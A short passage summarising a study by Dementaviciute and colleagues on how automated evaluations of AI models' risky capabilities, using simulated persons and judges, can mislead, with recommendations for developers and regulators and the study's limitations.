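Dementaviciute and colleagues warn that one low score can give a false sense of safety. They advise developers to use several tasks that match the danger being assessed, and to report refusals, including indirect ones, separately from success. Developers should also show how closely the scores follow general ability, use more than one judge or simulated person where possible, and check the results against human judgements. Regulators should ask what the model had to do and how the developer scored refusals.

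The study is limited because it tested adapted versions of the nine methods and relied mostly on one simulated person and one judge. When the researchers replaced the simulated person in two of the tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83.

It also doesn't show that human ratings disagree as much from one task to another. Similar disagreement is plausible, because many automated tests use tasks and measures taken from studies with people, but OpenAI's first two tests with human raters produced similar rankings. To settle this, researchers would need people to rate texts by the same fifteen models on several tasks.
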